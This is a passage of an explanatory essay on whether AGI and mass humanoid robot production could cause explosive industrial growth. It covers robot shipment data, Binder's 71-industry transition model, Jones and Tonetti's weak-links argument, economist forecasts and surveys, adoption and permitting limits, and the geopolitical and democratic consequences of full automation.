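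They conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Shulman's billion a year is far beyond this range. The growth in *AI 2027* is also much faster, with production reaching 12 million a year within about a year of superintelligence. Superintelligent managers and robot builders might close some of the gap, but the first factories would have to open before many robots were available to help. Even 10 million robots working around the clock would do the work of only about 30 million people, while billions of people do physical work.

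### Promises and deliveries

Humanoid production has so far kept up with Epoch's trend. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 shipments in the third quarter of 2026, as many as in all of 2025, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times the 2025 total. These counts are rough. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists first-half estimates of 19,100, 22,000 and over 30,000, and the highest covers only Chinese companies.

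These sales don't yet reflect much demand for robot labour. Counterpoint attributes most of the recent growth to robots that serve consumers in parks, shops and other public places. A company may buy one or two robots to attract visitors, far fewer than the hundreds a company would buy if they could replace its night shift.

Tesla has the most ambitious targets but has delivered no robots to outside customers. It has installed most of a production line in California for a million Optimus robots a year, and plans eventually to make 10 million a year in Texas. The Huxiu journalist 易 (2026) notes in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla has not disclosed how many it has made. Musk expects outside deliveries around the end of 2027, and says the Californian line will need at least another year to reach full speed. Tesla announced the conversion of that plant early in 2026 and began production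 by October, so it converted the plant about as quickly as Denain and Rivière suggest, but reaching full-speed production of a robot with some 10,000 parts is taking longer.

Chinese companies have smaller targets but ship far more humanoids, accounting for about 97% of third-quarter shipments. AgiBot had made 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). UBTech, which shipped about 4,500 in the third quarter, opened a plant in September that is meant to make more than 10,000 a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026).

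### Human workers in the meantime

Until there are enough robots, AI could direct people instead. Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold, but the evidence for that figure is weak. The estimate assumes that AI coaching would double workers' output, based on American labourers' pay, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour, and on studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. But pay also depends on location and seniority, which coaching wouldn't change. Top firms may also employ better workers, so multiplying this doubling by the threefold gain from better management could count some of the gain twice. The last doubling, from office workers moving into manual jobs, is a guess.

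The estimate also leaves out equipment. The three factors multiply to twelve, but in the textbook growth model, multiplying effective labour by twelve without adding machines raises output only about fivefold.

AI-directed workers could still matter a great deal at the start of the buildup. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories for 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, a small share of any large country's workforce. Lee accepts that AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread across the world.

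### Rebuilding the rest of industry

Robots would also need buildings, steel, machine tools and electricity. Binder has modelled how long the American economy would take to make enough of these, beginning with a simple case. Suppose investors put a share s of national output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything and grows at rate g. If each unit of annual output requires k units of capital, the new sector matches the old economy after

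t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s) years

Because of the logarithm, the share of output invested has only a weak effect on the time needed. Binder calculates that investing 13% of output, about what the United States now invests in physical capital, would double the economy in about five years, while investing 0.1% would double it in about twelve.

This simple case assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the new sector orders. But machinery and metals are a small part of American output, and investors would soon bid against each other for them. Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, and perhaps more people to work in factories during the boom. To account for the supply limits, his full model has 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it has. In the model, an ideal planner decides what to build while keeping household consumption at or above today's level.

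Machinery and metals can double within months in this model, because they start small and the planner can redirect a lot of resources to them. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the key industries to grow, because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a great deal of capital. Binder treats utilities' output as the best single measure of the economy's physical size. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, since people are using most of them and houses are poorly suited to factory work.

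The table gives the time until utilities reach two and four times their present output, with all equipment running day and night.

| Share of output invested | Average construction lag | Twice today's output | Four times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |
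| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 8.5 years |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 10 years |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. If half of output is invested and the lag is half a year, the second doubling takes 2.3 years, because by then the economy makes mostly machines, metals and power and is close to its steady doubling time. Investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand faster.

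These times are counted from when machines can already do every task, and they assume a planner who never builds the wrong thing. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated building sites would be slow. On the other hand, a boom in AI and robotics before full automation might already have enlarged the industries that matter. Binder's model reaches 20 million robots in about four years, and he finds it somewhat reassuring that this is roughly consistent with the production figures in Epoch's study. But robots don't limit growth in his model, so the agreement is little evidence that he has the timing of power plants right.

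### Power plants and steel

An average lag of half a year, or about a year of construction, looks most optimistic for power, at least in the United States. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Much of that time went on studies and permits, and a factory could avoid some of it by generating its own electricity. Nuclear plants are slow to build even with a permit. Construction of the two newest reactors at Vogtle in Georgia began in 2013, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024.

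Binder's lightweight solar design, which might double in weeks, would remove much of this constraint. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it the only public example its authors can think of of someone working out what an AI workforce would need to develop a specific technology. But engineers would first have to perfect the panels and build factories for them, so the design is more likely to speed up the second doubling than the first.

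China could plausibly reach the first doubling sooner than the United States, because it has more heavy industry and builds faster. In 2023 it accounted for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing value added, and the United States for about 17%. The difference is much larger in the heavy industries that limit how quickly the expansion can start. In 2024 China made about a billion tonnes of steel, and the United States about 80 million. China also installed about 277 gigawatts of solar power that year, against roughly 50 in the United States. Binder's transition times come from American data, and much of the delay arises because America makes so little of what new factories need.

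## Would unautomated tasks, slow adoption or politics hold growth down?

The four to five years estimated for the first doubling start when machines can do every task. Many economists think that is decades away, and that until then the tasks still left to people will keep output near its old trend.

### Weak links

Economists call tasks that production cannot do without "weak links", because the slowest of them limits output however cheap the others become. In an essay summarised in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, the combustion engine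 and the internet did not change that rate for long.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Output requires many tasks, and firms assign each one to machines or people, whichever is cheaper. Machines improve quickly, while people are assumed to improve by 0.5% a year, so machines gradually take over more tasks. Part of the output goes to research, which produces ideas that improve the machines and speed up automation further.

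Growth is limited in the model by a low elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, just as a car needs four wheels however many engines the factory has. At any value below one, including the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, unlimited amounts of some tasks still give limited output if the others are fixed.

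To fit the model to American history since 1950, they needed to know how much work machines had taken over. There are no official statistics on this, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one. By these estimates, the automated share across private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Combining this with data on productivity and incomes, they infer that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. They call the measurement "heroic", and if automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the gap could be as small as 0.1 points.

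The slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) project that if automation continues at its historical pace, income per person will be about 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060. Earlier drafts gave 19% and then 13% for 2060, so the figure is imprecise but small in every version. In the fastest scenario, every kind of machine improves as quickly as computers have. Growth reaches 13% a year in 2040, a doubling every five or six years, and income is then about three times its trend. In the March draft's version of this scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

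That simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.7%, but actual growth that year was not 4.7%. Its dates make more sense as years after a break with the past, so 13% growth would come about 20 years after the break. Neither scenario includes AGI arriving at any particular date. The slow one extrapolates from 70 years in which no machine could learn most human jobs, so it is more a forecast of growth without AGI than of growth after it.

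### If one task in twenty still needs people

The arithmetic of weak links is easiest when the elasticity is one half. Output then behaves like the number of trips a driver can make on a route with several stages. Making one stage instantaneous saves only the time spent on that stage. If a share s of all spending goes on tasks that become free, and the inputs to other tasks stay the same, output is multiplied by

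1/(1 − s)

Software is about 2% of GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5, making software free would raise output by about 2%, while making tasks that account for 95% of GDP free would raise it twentyfold. For any σ below one, making tasks with a share s of GDP free multiplies output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), so the gain depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP. Making it free and unlimited would add 14% to output if σ is 0.25, 50% if it is 0.5 and 238% if it is 0.75.

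This calculation leaves the same number of people doing the remaining tasks, but Binder points out that workers from the automated tasks could join them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. This matches the twentyfold above only by coincidence, because that growth came from firms using more of the free tasks to make up for the scarce one, while Binder keeps the mix of tasks fixed and has 20 times as many people do the scarce one. Both could happen together. The last column of the table gives the multiple by which output could then grow if machines did all the other tasks for free, assuming that workers start out evenly spread across tasks and are equally good at all of them.

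| Tasks still needing people | Workers stay, elasticity 0.3 | Workers stay, elasticity 0.5 | Workers move, fixed recipe | Workers move, elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 20 | 72 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 100 | 100 | 720 |

If only a few tasks still need people and workers can move into them, the economy could double at least four times before those tasks hold growth down, but perhaps only once if half of all tasks still need people. Binder expects AI to work out how to do the remaining tasks during those first doublings. That is a guess, though an economy twenty times the size could certainly spend more on the problem.

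Moving workers would take time. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Compared with a path without AI, pay rises 34% in other occupations and falls 11.5% in cognitive jobs. This gives cognitive workers a strong reason to switch, but nearly one in five of them is unemployed in 2030 because switching is hard. GDP grows by 15% a year, even though the scenario leaves out advances in robotics. The researchers attach no probability to this scenario.

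### GDP and physical output

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep doing for decades, including comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and rewiring a renovated building. An economy that makes steel and robots needs electricians, but it can expand without the other three kinds of work.

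GDP weights goods by their prices, so it gives less weight to goods as they become abundant. Suppose factory goods make up a fifth of spending, and their output doubles while everything else stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, GDP rises by 11%. A second doubling adds about 6%, and no number of doublings would raise GDP by more than 25% in total. This example assumes that people consume the goods. In an industrial explosion, most of them would go into new factories, and GDP would rise faster for as long as investors kept buying. But a country could still make a thousand times as many drones without its measured GDP rising nearly that much. Physical output could therefore grow very fast while GDP grows slowly, and physical output matters more for military power.

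### When no task needs people

The brake disappears from Jones and Tonetti's model if machines can do everything. Output is then proportional to capital, and capital grows at the rate

g = (share of output invested) ÷ (capital per unit of yearly output) − (yearly wear)

If ideas also keep improving the machines, the growth rate rises. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a review of such models by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek found that automating both production and research could make growth faster than exponential.

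Full automation alone doesn't guarantee fast growth. Jones and Tonetti start with an economy that invests 20% of its output, has capital worth two and a half years of output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Under full automation, the formula gives growth of 3% a year, about the same as before. Investing half of output raises that to 15%, and investing all of it to 35%, so the decision to reinvest matters as much as the ability to do without workers. These rates are lower than Binder's partly because Jones and Tonetti count houses and other capital that a robot economy would not need to copy.

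Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that explosive growth is possible in a standard textbook model, but argue that it needs five conditions at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, buyers and investors for the extra output, no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy much of it, and automated research. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Physical output could grow explosively without meeting all five conditions, because Binder's yearly doubling doesn't require new research or the automation of services such as kindergartens, but it would still need buyers and investors.

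Most of the remaining dispute is about when the last industrial tasks will stop needing people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critique of Jones and Tonetti, forecasts general-purpose robots with human-level skills around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) adds that Jones and Tonetti's model applies new ideas equally to all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at whichever task was holding up production. This is a good objection, because automating a task that limited the whole economy would be enormously profitable. But more spending cannot shorten every test, as Tesla's trouble with durable robot hands suggests.

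### What economists and forecasters expect

The lowest well-known estimate is by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, who calculated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. He considered only the tasks that AI seemed likely to do profitably in the near term, which Binder describes as freezing the AI of 2023 for ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with more generous inputs. Their estimates are roughly ten times higher. Neither calculation is about AGI, but the economist Tyler Cowen expects very capable AI and still thinks it will add only about half a percentage point a year, because slow sectors such as government, health care and education will hold back the rest.

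In a 2023 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the economist Matt Clancy stressed physical experiments, regulation and hard-to-automate tasks as obstacles to explosive growth. Tamay Besiroglu replied that AI able to replace workers would let the workforce grow as fast as investment allowed. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had found growth above 30% a year plausible this century but far from certain. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu later reviewed the arguments and gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, provided that AI can broadly replace human labour. They then founded the automation company Mechanize with Matthew Barnett. The three reject the idea that AI research alone would set off an intelligence explosion. They expect explosive growth to come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, which does not require superintelligence to come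 first.

In the most detailed recent survey, Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public to predict American GDP growth, both overall and in three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

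When forecasters weren't asked to assume a particular scenario, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. For the rapid scenario, economists predicted 3.3% in 2030 and 3.5% in 2050, while AI experts predicted 3.7% and 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Even at the highest of these rates, GDP would take about 13 years to double.

These forecasts are surprisingly low for a world with such robots. Respondents knew that the scenarios described what AI could do and that adoption might lag, and economists cited adoption delays, infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. A statistical breakdown showed that experts disagreed mainly about the economic effects of capable AI, and less about how soon it would arrive. The survey is good evidence that few economists expect an explosion, but weaker evidence about whether one would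 happen, because no forecaster has a track record with machines that can replace workers in general.

Later surveys are less specific. In October 2026 the Financial Times asked 94 economists which G20 countries would gain significantly from AI over the next ten years, and 54% said many or nearly all of them would (冷眸, *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, 2026). In another survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 80% of each group surveyed expected the end of 2030 to look much like 2026 (EconoTimes, *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030*, 2026).

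Moll has bet the philosopher Will MacAskill and Dwarkesh Patel that American real GDP per person won't rise by 15% or more in any year through 2033. Moll will pay $80,000 if it does and receive $20,000 if it doesn't, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Moll comes out ahead on average if the chance of such a rise is below 20%. Robin Hanson, whose extrapolation from past growth modes suggested doubling within days, supports Moll's side.

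### Slow adoption

A technology that works can still take decades to come into wide use. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that people, organisations and institutions change slowly, which limits how fast AI can transform the economy. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a 2005 desert race run by the American defence research agency DARPA.

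Binder replies that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion but not stop it. He calls a few years of delay a rounding error, given that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is a fair point about when an industrial explosion will happen, but a few years matter a great deal to whether one would follow soon after AGI.

His other reply is stronger. He compares AGI to the arrival of skilled workers, who can fit into an existing company without anyone redesigning it. Moll and Imas reject that comparison, and AGI that needs a data centre, a robot body and a new safety procedure is certainly harder to bring into a company than a person is. But an industrial explosion does not require most companies to adopt AI. A few firms could build new factories around robots while hospitals and law offices carried on as before. Slow adoption would hold back GDP more than it held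 back those factories, but it would still affect them through their suppliers, particularly if mines and electricity companies were slow to change.

### Permits and public opposition

New factories also need land, power lines and permission. An economy that doubles every year has to build roughly as much each year as already exists. A town that accepted one robot factory might face two the next year and four the year after. Permits already delay American power projects, and opposition would probably grow as construction spread.

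Losing their jobs would give people another reason to object. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the public supported broad measures such as a job guarantee, which only 13.7% of economists favoured. Many voters might support more intervention than economists recommend, though the survey doesn't show that they would ban robots.

Binder expects regulation to slow deployment but thinks it would be very hard to stop it everywhere. If one American state banned the robots, construction and its profits would move to another state. If the United States held back and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Binder therefore expects some country would always allow deployment. Shulman similarly suggested the United Arab Emirates as a host.

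### How much a head start is worth

If output doubles every T years, a lead of L years multiplies a country's relative production by 2^(L/T). In Binder's example, output doubles every year, so a two-year lead means four times the production. With the two-year doubling time that seems realistic without fossil fuels, the same lead means only twice the production. During the first phase, when doubling takes four or five years, it means 1.3 to 1.4 times the production. Rivals would therefore have some time to react before a small lead became decisive.

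Countries would also start with different amounts of industry. If American industry doubled every year, it would take about ten months to reach China's present level in manufacturing and more than three and a half years in steel. A two-year American lead in AGI might not be enough to overcome China's advantage in the industries that supply weapons.

If one country pulled far ahead, the military consequences would be severe. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce its rivals in everything from artillery shells to drones, while needing no defence workers and fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with enough machines and raw materials could then have more firepower than a populous one. Production alone would not decide a war, because nuclear weapons would still deter attack and factories are easy targets. Jones warns that weak links can make AI's harms arrive faster than its benefits,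 since damaging one link can stop the whole chain. For example, a rival that could not match an automated economy's output might still be able to disable its power grid.

Authoritarian governments might have an advantage in the early years because they can overrule local objections more easily and force their people to consume less. In Binder's model of the transition, raising investment from 30% to 50% of output brings the first doubling forward by about a year. But democracies have made similar sacrifices in wartime, so the advantage depends on whether voters see the race as an emergency.

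Rival countries might still limit a robot-driven build-up, because few could start one alone. A small country that welcomed robot factories would need chips from TSMC and, at first, robots from China. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the build-up, as *AI 2040* recommends, they could enforce the limits on many other countries by controlling those exports. They could also check on each other, since steelworks and power plants are much harder to hide than software. The agreement would get harder to maintain as more countries learned to make chips and robots. Local vetoes can also matter, even if factories move to friendlier places, because copper has to be mined where it is found and transmission lines have to cross people's land.

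### Citizens whose work is no longer needed

The same machines would change the balance of power within countries. Governments have long needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and Binder argues that this need has helped keep governments accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position, because whoever controlled the robots could fund and defend the state without popular support.

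Not all oil states have gone that way. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it kept them. But Norwegian governments still needed people to run the oil industry, the civil service and the army, and a fully automated state would not. Citizens would be in a stronger position if they secured part-ownership of the machines, and legal control over how the state could use them, before employers and armies stopped needing people.
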